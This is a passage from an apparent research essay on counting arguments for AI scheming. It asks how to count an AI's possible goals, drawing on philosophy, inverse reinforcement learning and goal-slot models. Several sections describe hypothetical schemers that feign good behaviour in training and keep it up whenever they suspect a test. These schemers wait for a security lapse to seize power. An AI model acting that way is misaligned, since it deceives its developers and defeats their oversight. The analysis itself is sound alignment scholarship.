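Many of the remaining goals extend past the episode but give the AI no reason to scheme. An AI with a deadline of step 101 could gain at most one extra step of coin collecting by winning its freedom. If a schemer couldn't use any power it gained until after step 2,000, only deadlines later than that would make scheming worthwhile.

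| Deadlines on the list | Goals in total | Reach past step 100 | Earn full reward | Give a reason to scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,901 | 8,000 |
| Powers of two | 14 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Powers of ten | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Of the goals that earn full reward, 81% lead to scheming on the first list, 43% on the second and 33% on the third. The AI, its training and the opportunities to scheme are the same in every row. On the list with powers of two, every goal that earns full reward extends past the episode, but only because 100 isn't a power of two.

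### Could anything really have such a goal?

One way to shorten the list is to argue that the odd goals aren't real candidates. The best-known odd preference in philosophy comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any on future Tuesdays. The man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a calendar convention. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

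Parfit thinks this pattern of concern is irrational, because the fact that agony will happen on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. He objects to caring less about equal pains because of a property that is "purely positional" and draws an arbitrary line. Another of his imaginary men cares equally about everything that happens to him in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks eleven months from now. Parfit doesn't object to desires merely for being strange. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants parsley on the moon simply because they like the idea, and calls it an excellent whim.

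A goal with a deadline is similar. If a training saint wants gold coins during an episode that ends at step 100, it cares about a coin at step 100 but not about an identical coin at step 101. Parfit was writing about suffering, not coins, and wanting coins only until step 100 may be more like wanting parsley on the moon. But if a ban on arbitrary lines removed the Tuesday goals, it would be hard to justify keeping the saint's. The ban would still allow "as many coins as possible over all time", which can lead to scheming.

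Calling a goal irrational doesn't show that gradient descent can't produce it, as with Broome's rule about outcomes. A stronger reason to leave Tuesday goals off the list would be that they make no sense when spelled out. Sharon Street argues in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) that they can make a good deal of sense. Richard Chappell recounts and disputes her argument in "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009).

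Street distinguishes two ways to understand the case. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he regrets the operation he arranged on Monday. His Monday self schemes to make sure that his Tuesday self suffers, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the arrangement. This resembles the AI whose goal will be replaced at step T.

In the other, the man is indifferent to Tuesday pain at all times, including on Tuesdays. Street calls her version of this character Indy and imagines that some strange evolutionary history has made him this way. Every Tuesday he feels pain but isn't troubled by it, rather like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Described like this, he no longer seems obviously irrational.

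Chappell replies that Indy isn't truly indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. He cares whether pain makes him suffer, and on Tuesdays it happens not to. As a test, Chappell has Indy choose between two sessions on a machine that controls his experiences. One will give him intense suffering on a Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe it is Wednesday. The other will give him moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If he picks the Wednesday session, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all, and if he picks the Tuesday one, he is as unreasonable as Parfit's man.

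The test is useful for individuating goals, whatever one thinks about rationality. Suppose an AI ignores coins every Tuesday. Its goal might include an exception for Tuesdays, or weekly maintenance might dim its cameras so that it doesn't recognise coins that day. Moving the maintenance to Thursday would help show which explanation is right. If the AI then started ignoring coins on Thursdays instead, its goal was the ordinary one, and the dimmed cameras had caused it to ignore coins on Tuesdays.

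Some, but not all, apparently gerrymandered goals would disappear from the list in this way. Chappell's version of the case is a man whose psychology is the same every day and whose preferences refer to Tuesday as such. Chappell considers this man irrational but describes him without contradiction. Tuesday-indifference is therefore at least coherent, and there is no obvious reason to leave it off a list of possible goals.

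### Lewis on natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis had a more systematic reason for preferring ordinary goals to odd ones. He thought some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. For example, being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Natural Properties*). Lewis uses this idea in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) to explain how a person's inner states can be about one thing rather than another.

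Lewis begins by requiring that an interpretation fit a person's behaviour. An interpretation gives each possible world a probability, representing the person's beliefs, and a value, representing their desires. It fits if the person always does something that is best by those beliefs and desires, given the person's evidence. Lewis shows that far too many interpretations meet this requirement.

Suppose an AI has exactly the same evidence and does exactly the same things in two possible worlds. The worlds differ only in a distant galaxy the AI never observes, which is full of coins in world A and full of staples in world B. One interpretation gives A a probability of 0.09 and a value of 10, and B a probability of 0.01 and a value of 0. Swapping the two pairs of numbers leaves the combined probability of A and B at 0.1 and their probability-weighted average value at 9. Fit depends only on those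 two figures, so the swapped interpretation explains the AI's behaviour equally well. On the swapped interpretation, however, the AI expects and wants a galaxy full of staples. Lewis admits that his model of interpretation is drastically simplified, but he conjectures that a more realistic one would have the same problem.

His solution is to add a principle of charity, which favours interpretations on which a person's beliefs and desires are reasonable for someone who has lived that person's life. Among other things, charity favours natural properties. In Lewis's example, we could interpret a person as wanting a long life, or as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case a life lasting an even number of weeks. If both interpretations fit equally well, the person wants a long life. Lewis would call the content of that desire more eligible.

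Eligibility is a matter of degree and rules nothing out. Lewis discusses "quaddition", an operation invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke that gives the same answers as addition for small numbers but always gives 5 for large ones. Lewis says that someone doing ordinary arithmetic is adding, because quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", meaning its definition has an extra "or". But a person could decide to quadd instead, though it would take a special effort.

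We should therefore count an odd goal separately only when an AI would have to differ in some way to have it. If everything about an AI fits "coins" and "caples" equally well, it wants coins, and "caples" is a bad description of it rather than another goal it might have. If the AI's planning includes a step that checks the date and switches to staples after T, its workings fit "caples" better, and it has a different goal. This rule excludes mere redescriptions, but it still counts every odd goal that an AI could be built to pursue.

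### Who decides what is natural?

Lewis's rule depends on "coin" being more natural than "caple", and an AI might not classify things as people do. Lewis holds that the AI's concepts make no difference, because green would have been more natural than grue even if nobody had ever existed to think about either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sceptics regard this as a projection of human concerns onto the world. The charity principle raises a similar worry because it appeals to the desires that "we" would find reasonable, and it is unclear whether such human judgements are a good guide to a neural network's desires.

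Even if naturalness is objective, it may not help much to distinguish coins from caples. Lewis expected physics to discover the most natural properties, and he ranked every other property by how long and complicated its definition in terms of those would be. A definition of "coin" in terms of particles would have to cover money, governments and mints. The philosopher Theodore Sider has raised the worry that greenness and grueness might both have only infinite definitions in such terms, which would make them equally natural on Lewis's ranking. Coins and caples might be equally natural for the same reason.

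The history of jade suggests that a single goal can be directed at things that don't form a natural kind. In the nineteenth century, the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered that people were using the word "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. In chemical terms, a jade collector before Damour wanted jadeite or nephrite, which looks gerrymandered, but the collector surely had one goal. An AI might likewise form a single concept in training that covers what people would consider an arbitrary mixture of objects. Wanting those objects could be as simple for the AI as wanting jade was for the collector.

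Naturalness also fails to exclude some goals that seem just as odd as the Tuesday ones. In *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010), Chappell replaces Tuesdays with the phases of the moon, which are natural rather than conventional. His imaginary agent cares fully about pain under a full moon, half as much under a half moon, and not at all under a new moon. The agent's preferences track a natural property, but they still seem crazy. A commenter on the post adds that no two events are alike in every natural respect, since they differ at least in time or place. We need a way to pick out the relevant similarities, and a list of natural properties doesn't supply one.

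Some concepts seem likely to turn up in very different minds. The philosophers Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne suggest that intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe are far more likely to have a word for triangles than a word for figures with three to five sides, none more than one and a half times as long as another. That seems right, and it gives some reason to expect an AI to have the concept of a triangle. It gives much less reason to expect the concept of a coin, since coins are not a deep feature of the universe, though an AI trained on human writing would probably acquire that concept anyway because people talk about coins.

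The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta raises a further challenge by imagining a rival to naturalness called "graturalness", on which grue scores higher than green. He asks why we should value learning about natural properties more than gratural ones, and argues that every explanation has an equally good counterpart favouring gratural properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this argument may prove too much, since hardly any claim about what is valuable for its own sake would survive it. For predicting an AI's goals, though, it may be possible to answer the challenge without appealing to value, because learning itself may favour natural goals.

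### Does learning favour natural goals?

In a reply to Belrose and Pope's essay against counting arguments, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth agreed that an AI's internal symbol for its goal need not correspond neatly to anything in its environment. But he expects evolution, gradient descent and other kinds of learning to push such symbols towards a rough match with natural structures in the world.

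Wentworth uses "natural structures" to mean what he calls natural latents. A natural latent is, roughly, information that many parts of a system share. Once we know it, examining one part gives us no further information about the others, and we can work out the latent from different samples of the parts. The temperature of the gas in a sealed tank is an example, because a thermometer in any corner will give the same reading.

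This idea explains what is wrong with caples better than a ban on dates does. After looking at a hundred coins, an AI can predict fairly well what the next coin will look like, whenever it turns up. But if it looks at a hundred caples before step T, all of them coins, it learns nothing about the staples that will count as caples later. A speaker of the caple language could describe the same facts in their own terms, but the AI's camera would still record much the same image of a coin before and after T, and a different image of a staple. Norton says this kind of ordinary fact breaks Goodman's symmetry. The answer therefore depends partly on the AI's sensors and data, so an AI with very different sensors might settle on different structures.

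Wentworth's expectation is a prediction about training, so experiments could test it. If networks with different starting weights and different data developed the same internal concepts, that would be evidence that those concepts reflect structures in the world and aren't just products of the training process. A more direct test would be to reward an AI for collecting objects that fit several goals at once, some ordinary and some gerrymandered, and then put it in situations where those goals require different actions. If Wentworth is right, the AI would usually pursue one of the ordinary goals.

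Evidence about concepts wouldn't be enough by itself, because a gerrymandered goal can consist entirely of natural parts. "Coins, except on Tuesdays" combines two useful concepts, and an AI that had learned human schedules would have both. We would also need evidence that training avoids arbitrary combinations. One reason to think it does is that an exception needs extra machinery, such as a check on the date, and training doesn't reward machinery that has no effect on the score. This is close to a penalty on goals with long descriptions. But the reason doesn't apply when the exception affects the score. If developers rewarded an AI for coins on most days and for staples on Tuesdays, the obvious goal for it to learn would include the Tuesday exception.

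Wentworth's view is also more useful for predicting what an AI will want than how far into the future its goal will extend. Coins, gold and staples are plausible natural structures, but it is less clear whether "within the episode" is one. The end of the episode is a real boundary for gradient descent, but the AI may be unable to tell where that boundary is. If so, the natural goal for it to learn may be "coins", with no deadline.

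## Goals that differ only in situations that never arise

An AI that wants coins and an AI that wants coins except on Tuesdays after 2040 will behave differently only if they are still running after 2040. If their developers shut both down in 2030, they will never behave differently. Anyone counting goals has to decide whether such a pair is one goal or two, and the more reasonable choice depends partly on why the situation that would separate them never arises.

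### Four ways for a situation not to arise

Suppose an AI collects gold coins in a large building. Its goal may also have implications for situations of the following kinds:

- Impossible situations. The AI picks up a coin and the coin turns into a staple. Nothing in the building works like that.
- Possible but unreachable situations. A vault with no door contains silver coins. The AI could pick them up if it were inside, but no series of moves gets it there.
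- Reachable situations that the AI avoids. There are copper coins in the basement. The AI could fetch them, but it always finds gold upstairs, so it never goes down.
- Situations that are absent from training but that the AI meets later. After training, the developers open a new wing full of gold cupcakes.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, distinguish impossible steps from unreachable ones. A step is possible if the action has some chance of producing the resulting state. It is reachable if it lies on a possible path from a state where the agent might start.

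Only the new wing is certain to matter in practice. Two AIs that disagree about cupcakes will act differently when they find some. A disagreement about the vault makes no difference while the building stays as it is, but if someone cuts a door into the vault after training, the vault becomes just like the new wing.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Langosco and colleagues, describes an AI trained in a video game to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. As a commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* recounts, the AI learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. The two goals had led to the same behaviour in every original level, so nothing in training could favour one over the other until someone moved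 the coin.

### Goals as reward functions

Most of the precise work on this problem represents a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of an environment or to each step from one state to the next. Here the number represents how much the agent itself values that state or step, and it needn't match the reward that developers give in training.

A policy specifies what the agent does in each state. We evaluate a policy by the average total reward it produces, usually giving later rewards less weight (discounting). A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher average total.

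Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function behind a policy. Researchers in this field have worked out which reward functions can't be told apart by observing a given kind of behaviour. Their results amount to a detailed theory of when two goals are the same by the behavioural criterion.

### What behaviour in one building leaves open

Suppose we could watch the AI in its building forever. If it is slightly noisy, so that it favours better actions but sometimes takes each of the others, it will eventually try everything within reach. Skalse and colleagues prove that even this unlimited record places no constraint on the rewards for steps the AI can't reach, so the silver coins in the vault could be worth nothing to it, or a billion.

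If the AI is perfectly rational, it never visits the basement, so its behavior also leaves the rewards there undetermined, within limits. Suppose the gold upstairs is worth 10 to the AI, it can make only one trip, and there is no discounting. Since it goes upstairs, the whole trip to the basement must be worth less than 10. The copper coins could be worth 0 or −1,000. They could even be worth 50 if taking the stairs down were worth −45, because the trip would then be worth only 5. As Skalse and colleagues put it, the rewards on the way into an avoided area may have to "compensate" for what is inside.

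Two goals that produce the same behaviour can therefore differ in any way about the vault, but under both goals the basement must not be worth the trip.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every state is reachable, and note that one can remove any states that aren't. They describe this as mainly a theoretical convenience, and it is harmless as long as the environment never changes. However, removing unreachable states can change a count of goals, because two goals that differ only with regard to the vault would be counted as one.

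### Trying every building

A scientist can learn more about a mouse by changing the maze than by watching the mouse in one maze forever. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to reward functions. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if both have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the available actions, the probabilities of their outcomes and the discount rate. A difference in how two goals value the inside of a locked vault therefore matters, because the agent can enter the vault in some of those environments.

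The only differences that still don't matter are the choice of units and of a zero point. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, gives an equivalent reward function. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns the first set into the second. Amin and Singh say that such functions aren't really different, just as a price is the same in dollars and in cents.

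They use this to separate two reasons why we may be unable to identify a reward function. Representational unidentifiability, which no experiment can remove, comes from the choice of units and zero point and from the fact that an agent with no preferences could behave in any way. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the observed behaviour would be optimal under two reward functions that aren't equivalent, and more experiments can remove it. If the experimenter can build any environment, a small number of experiments is enough to identify the reward function to a given precision, up to units and zero point.

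"The same behaviour in every environment" can be defined in more than one way, and the definition affects which goals count as the same. In a follow-up paper, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person who brings the same private reward function to a series of tasks, each of which adds its own reward. They prove that two private reward functions are equivalent across all tasks if and only if they differ by a constant, so doubling every private reward now makes a difference.

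Suppose a driver values leaving room for the neighbouring cars at 1, and a task adds a reward of 1.5 for squeezing into a space that boxes someone in. The driver squeezes in. A second driver, whose private values are all twice as large, values leaving room at 2 and parks somewhere else. If no task ever added a reward, the two drivers would make the same choices everywhere. They have one goal by the 2016 definition and two by the 2017 definition. Both definitions require the same behaviour in every scenario for two goals to count as one, but the later paper allows more scenarios.

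It is unclear which definition would suit an AI better. The strength of an AI's wants matters if developers often add incentives to whatever it already wants, but if they never do, we could treat that strength as an arbitrary choice of units.

Amin and colleagues also study what happens when the observer can't choose the tasks. If the same task keeps coming up, the observer learns little more about the private reward function, but it can do well by copying what the person did last time. It is likely to make mistakes on unfamiliar tasks. They give an algorithm that limits the total number of serious mistakes to roughly the square of the number of states. This guarantee assumes that the person demonstrates the right behaviour after each mistake. For a schemer, one unfamiliar situation could be enough, and there might be no chance to correct it afterwards.

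### One goal or two, depending on the use

Skalse and Abate give a general method that covers all these definitions. They choose something that can be computed from a reward function, such as its optimal policies in a certain environment, and put two reward functions in the same group if and only if the result is the same for both. They call this grouping an invariance partition. Each choice of what to compute gives its own partition, and which one is suitable depends on what we want to use the reward function for.

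Two of their partitions can group the same pair of reward functions differently. Suppose an AI can choose A, B or C. One reward function assigns them 3, 2 and 1, and another assigns them 3, 1 and 2. A is the best choice under both, so the two functions fall in the same group if we compare only optimal policies, but in different groups if we compare the order of all policies, because they rank B and C differently. That difference would affect an optimal choice only if A became unavailable.

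Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions put all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
- Shifting reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average.
- Paying the agent for entering each state and charging it the same amount for leaving, with an adjustment for discounting.

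The behaviour of a noisy agent of the standard kinds is enough to determine this order, but a perfectly rational agent usually reveals only which policies are best. An agent whose preferences change over time may not reveal even that, as Skalse and Abate (2025) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. In their example, an agent divides a reward *t* steps away by 1 + *t*. Joining a gym gives it a reward of −1 now, exercising gives −16 at the next step, and the benefits give 30 at the step after that. The whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it prefers to go home. It never exercises, although it could and once preferred to.

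A reward function inferred in one environment can also fail completely in another that is almost the same. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent on a grid with a slippery floor. When the agent tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and its other moves slip in the same way. To fit numbers to their example, suppose the first reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any move that ends further left. The second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Trying to go right is worth 1 on average under both functions, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, so an agent maximizing either one tries to go right. If someone dries the floor, only straight moves happen, and an agent with the first function goes right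 while an agent with the second goes left.

All these moves had already happened many times on the slippery floor. The new element was the chance to choose a straight move without risking a diagonal one. A list of the states an AI has never visited would miss this kind of difference. Skalse and Abate prove that similar pairs exist whenever the odds in the new environment differ at all from those in the old one. Their proof relies on rewards that depend on where a step ends up, and they note that it does not apply if rewards can depend only on the state and the action taken. According to Skalse and colleagues, when the two environments have very different reachable states, the reward function a learner arrives at depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to favour some answers over others.

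Even trying every environment doesn't always separate two reward functions. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, put here in terms of a lever, pulling the lever may leave the agent where it is or move it next door. One reward function gives 1 for pulling and staying and 0.5 for pulling and moving, while the other swaps these numbers. Both give 0 for everything else. The odds of each result can vary between environments, but the agent can't choose the result, so with either reward function it tries to pull the lever as much as possible. The two functions order all policies alike in every such environment, even though they rank the two results differently. To separate them, we would have to let the agent choose directly between the two results of the same pull, which none of these environments allows.

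### Sixteen goals, or seven

A small example shows how unreachable situations affect a count. Suppose an AI can bring about outcome A, B or C, but not a fourth outcome, D. A goal gives each outcome a value of 0 or 1, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible value functions. We want to know the share of goals for which the AI will definitely choose A because it is the only best outcome within reach.

| What counts as one goal | Goals in total | Goals that definitely lead to A | Share |
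|---|---|---|---|
| A value for each of the four outcomes | 16 | 2 | 12.5% |
| A ranking of the four outcomes | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| A value for each reachable outcome | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| A set of best reachable outcomes | 7 | 1 | 14.3% |

There are only 15 rankings because "everything is worth 0" and "everything is worth 1" both rank all four outcomes equally. Amin and Singh's definition would also give 15, since D is reachable in some environments. Ignoring D leaves eight value functions. If we care only about which reachable outcomes are best, two of these eight count as the same goal, leaving seven, because the AI is indifferent among A, B and C whether it values them all at 0 or all at 1.

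The third row has half as many goals as the first, but the share is still one in eight. D splits every goal into two, one that values D and one that doesn't, so the proportions stay the same. Since a counting argument depends on proportions rather than totals, unreachable situations may seem harmless to it.

But the split isn't always even. Suppose we count rankings with any number of levels, allowing ties. There are 13 ways to rank A, B and C, and A is the sole winner in 3 of them, or 23%. If we include D, there are 75 rankings, and A beats both B and C in 19 of them, or 25%. The share rises because D can go in more places when A, B and C have fewer ties, so including it multiplies those rankings more. If A, B and C are on three different levels, D has seven possible places, since it can tie with any of them or go into one of four gaps. If all three are tied, D has only three. As we add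 more unreachable outcomes, the share approaches one in three, even though the AI's options stay the same.

Unreachable places could also make the numbers of schemer and non-schemer goals more unequal, because a schemer's goal may cover the whole future of the universe, including many places nothing will ever reach, while a training saint's goal covers only the episode.

### Must different goals lead to different behaviour?

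In a footnote to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope claim that goals supervene on behaviour, meaning that an agent's goal can't change without a change in its behaviour "in some possible scenario". They add that a difference in goals that didn't affect behaviour in any scenario would have no practical consequences. They treat this as a sign that behaviour is more basic than goals, though they concede that the argument isn't conclusive, because someone might reduce goals directly to brain states.

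If the claim is true, each complete pattern of behaviour fits at most one goal, so the number of patterns is an upper limit on the number of goals. There could be fewer goals than patterns, because AIs with the same goal can behave differently, as with the AIs that value red and blue coins equally but pick them up in a different order.

The claim also has apparent counterexamples. An AI that is indifferent to everything could happen to collect coins in every possible scenario, since no policy is better than any other for it. As Amin and Singh point out, no series of experiments can rule out an indifferent agent. A goal reductionist will probably reply that an AI that collects coins in every possible scenario does want coins, and that calling it indifferent adds nothing. This reply seems reasonable, but it assumes the reductionist view that the claim was supposed to support.

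Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise a more general problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that produces the given policy whatever reward function it receives.

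In a less artificial pair, one AI wants coins and always takes the action it ranks best, and the other hates coins and always takes the action it ranks worst. Both collect coins in every environment, so testing them in more environments won't tell them apart. Preferring the simpler explanation won't either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reversing both the planner and the reward function adds very little complexity.

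We can rescue the claim by holding the planner fixed, as the behavioural criterion does when it compares agents with the same beliefs and abilities. This seems fair when the alternative is an AI that perfectly sabotages itself, since training is unlikely to produce one. It is harder to justify with mediocre agents. An AI that usually loses at chess might want to win and play badly, or it might want to lose and be fairly good at it. We have to know how competent the AI is before we can infer its goal from its behaviour.

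Belrose and Pope's reason for their claim also supports a different claim. If practical consequences are what matter, we should ignore differences that show only in possible scenarios that never happen. They use a narrower range in the main text of their essay, where they say that training has to produce systems that behave the right way in every scenario the systems are likely to encounter.

The number of goals we count can depend on which scenarios we consider. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at little black dots. In a pond where nearly all black dots are flies, both aims lead to the same snaps, so we count one goal over the scenarios the frog is likely to encounter. If we add a laboratory where someone throws black pellets, we count two.

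Even if goals supervene on behaviour, it doesn't follow that behaviour is more basic. A goal realist can also accept supervenience, because if goals cause behaviour, one would expect different goals to produce different behaviour in some possible situation. Similarly, a difference in temperature would show up on some possible thermometer, but temperature isn't just a set of thermometer readings.

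### Paperclips, staples and the range of scenarios

The choice of range has its largest effect on schemers. Suppose four AIs all earn full reward in training. The first is a training saint that wants gold coins on the episode. The second is a schemer that wants paperclips, and the third is a schemer that wants staples. The fourth is a schemer that wants paperclips except in galaxies too distant for anything ever to reach, where it would prefer staples. Assume that the three schemers are equally patient and cautious, and that none can safely make anything until it holds power.

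| Situations in the comparison | AIs that behave alike | Scheming goals |
|---|---|---|
| Training | All four | None separate from the saint's |
| The above, and the first safe chance to seize power | The three schemers | 1 out of 2 |
| The above, and what the AI does with power wherever it can reach | The two that make paperclips | 2 out of 3 |
| Every possible situation | None | 3 out of 4 |

Comparing behaviour in training alone merges the schemers with each other as well as with the saint.

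Suppose schemers could want any of a thousand different objects. The second row still has one scheming goal for each honest one, since every schemer seizes power when it safely can. The third row, ignoring the distant galaxies, has a thousand scheming goals for each honest one. The overwhelming majority that the counting argument relies on therefore comes from differences in what schemers would do after seizing power. Someone who only wants to know whether an AI will seize power doesn't need to distinguish goals that way.

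A defender of the counting argument could reply that gradient descent selects settings of the weights rather than patterns of behaviour, and that wanting paperclips may require different weights from wanting staples even if the two never lead to different actions. This may well be right, but it is a reason to count goals by internal differences rather than by differences in behaviour.

The third row includes only situations the AI could reach, which makes the number of goals an AI could have depend on how good a company's security is. That is hard to believe. Suppose the security is so good that no AI could ever seize power, but the AIs don't know this and keep waiting for a chance. The paperclip schemer and the staple schemer will then never act differently in any reachable situation, so they count as having the same goal. If a security flaw made seizing power possible, they would count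 as having different goals. Including every possible situation avoids this result, but then goals again count as distinct even if they differ only about distant galaxies or any other exception someone can describe.

Developers could also simulate some of the missing situations. An AI that mistakes a simulation for the real world might start making paperclips as soon as it believes it has won, whereas the staple schemer would make staples. Developers could then tell the two apart even in a building that neither could ever leave. But an AI that suspected a test would keep collecting coins, so the simulation would not reveal its goal.

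## Would goals represented inside the AI settle which are distinct?

If a schemer collects coins whenever it suspects a test, its developers can't tell from its behaviour whether it wants paperclips or staples, but they might be able to tell by looking inside it. Suppose the AI stores its objective in one place, and the rest of the network uses that objective whenever it makes a plan. We could then say that two AIs have different goals if and only if they store different objectives. The paperclip schemer and the staple schemer would have different goals even if the company's security kept both from ever making anything.

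### Slots and tangles

Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, calls such a place a "goal slot". The "goal-pursuing engine" is everything else the AI uses to get what it wants, such as its model of the world and its ability to work out means to an end. People who compare schemers with training saints usually picture the same engine with different contents in the slot. On that picture, gradient descent could turn a saint into a schemer by changing only the contents of the slot.

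An AI that divides up like this has what Carlsmith calls clean goal-directedness. In an AI with messy goal-directedness, what looks like the pursuit of a goal comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that different situations trigger. It may then be hard to separate the AI's goals from its beliefs, subgoals and skills.

Carlsmith thinks of this as a spectrum, with humans somewhere in the middle. A person can often do an unfamiliar task on the first try after hearing it described, which suggests an engine that can serve many purposes. But the same person may have no desire for cookies until they walk past the jar, and then take one without having decided to. He expects AIs to be mixed too. Having to cope with many environments favours explicit reasoning about means and ends, while having to act fast in a few favours rules of thumb. A trader with good instincts about bonds may beat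 one who reasons through every trade, even though those instincts would fail in cryptocurrency.

The messier an AI is internally, the less there is to compare when deciding whether two goals are distinct. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal welfare, while Fred simply enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because horror and pity will distract Bob however hard he tries. Carlsmith uses the example to question whether schemers would perform as well as saints, but it is also a problem for the slot proposal, because giving Bob Fred's goal would require changing what Bob notices, what he feels and how he moves his hands, not just rewriting a single entry.

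Messiness might also affect the two sides of the counting argument unequally. A schemer has to calculate that behaving well will bring it power, and be ready to stop when the calculation comes out differently. A helpful assistant could earn much of its reward through well-trained habits. Carlsmith is therefore somewhat inclined to think that schemers need cleaner goal-directedness than saints do, though he doesn't press the point. If he is right, counting the possible contents of a goal slot would leave out many non-schemers, because they have no such slot.

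Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce goal slots. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that fully separating a goal from the engine that pursues it is inefficient. An engine that could serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for its present goal, and it can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. John Wentworth replied that a system can develop separate parts even if training shapes it as a whole, just as organisms became very modular although evolution shaped them as wholes. He still thought that Belrose and Pope's case against realism was probably mostly right about language models, though wrong about humans.

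### Huemer's rule and the second line of attack

If Belrose and Pope are right to reject the principle of indifference altogether, it doesn't matter whether AIs have goal slots. They also argue against goal realism, for readers who would keep the principle in Huemer's restricted form, which allows indifference only over explanatory variables.

Suppose an unknown process picks a length between 0 and 2 metres, and a machine cuts a square sheet with sides of that length. If we spread probability evenly over lengths, the probability that the sheet's area is below 1 square metre is one half. If we spread it evenly over areas, which range from 0 to 4 square metres, the probability is one quarter. Huemer's rule gives one half, because the length explains the area.

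The rule also gives goal realists an answer to Belrose and Pope's parody about memorising training data. The parody counts the ways a network could behave on new inputs, but behaviour is what needs explaining, so a realist can reject the parody and still count goals. Belrose and Pope can block this answer only by showing that goals don't come before behaviour in the order of explanation.

The realist's position seems weak even if AIs have goal slots. A slot's contents may explain an AI's behaviour, but the network's weights explain the contents, and the training data, starting weights and training algorithm explain the final weights. Huemer's rule, as Belrose and Pope quote it, lets us derive probabilities from "something even more fundamental" than the nearest explanation. Anyone who follows it consistently should start from whatever determines the goals and work forward to them. The rule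 also gives no way to divide up the explanatory variable, so even someone who started with slot contents would have to decide when two slots contain the same thing.

### Copies of one Bible

A well-known count of possible AIs shows how easily the answer can shift. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) uses an analogy he credits to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. God wants people to follow the Bible, and three people do so for different reasons. Jesus Christ follows it because he already wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows the Bible to stay out of hell.

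The Pascals correspond to schemers. Hubinger says there is essentially only one possible Christ, since there is only one way to have God's values. There are more Luthers, because a Luther can point to any of several equivalent Bibles, including two copies with the same text. There are far more Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything.

In an AI, "pointing" would work roughly like this. Early in training, a crude gold-coin detector drives the AI's actions. Meanwhile, the AI develops, in its world model, a much better account of what gold coins are, or of what its developers want. Training then replaces the crude detector with a link to that account. If the world model contains two equivalent accounts, the link could lead to either.

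Two Luthers with different copies of the same Bible may have one goal or two, depending on what their links to those copies represent. A representation's vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, and its content is what that state represents. The two Luthers have different vehicles, because their links lead to different places, but the contents may be the same. Suppose a printer's error turns "thou shalt not steal" into "thou shalt steal" in one copy. If the Luther who owns it starts stealing, he wanted to obey that particular book. If he compares it with other copies and corrects the error, he wanted to obey the text, so he may have had the same goal as the other Luther. Researchers could run a similar test on an AI by editing one of the two accounts in its world model.

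Hubinger seems to switch between counting vehicles and counting contents. He gets one Christ by counting contents, since a network could presumably store God's values in many forms, but he gets many Luthers partly by counting vehicles. Counting only vehicles would give many Christs, and counting only contents might reduce all the Luthers who want to obey the text to one. The Pascals would probably still be the most numerous, because they want different things, but the size of their majority would change. This matters because Hubinger wanted to estimate how easy each kind of model is to specify, which depends on that size.

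### A slot with eight codes

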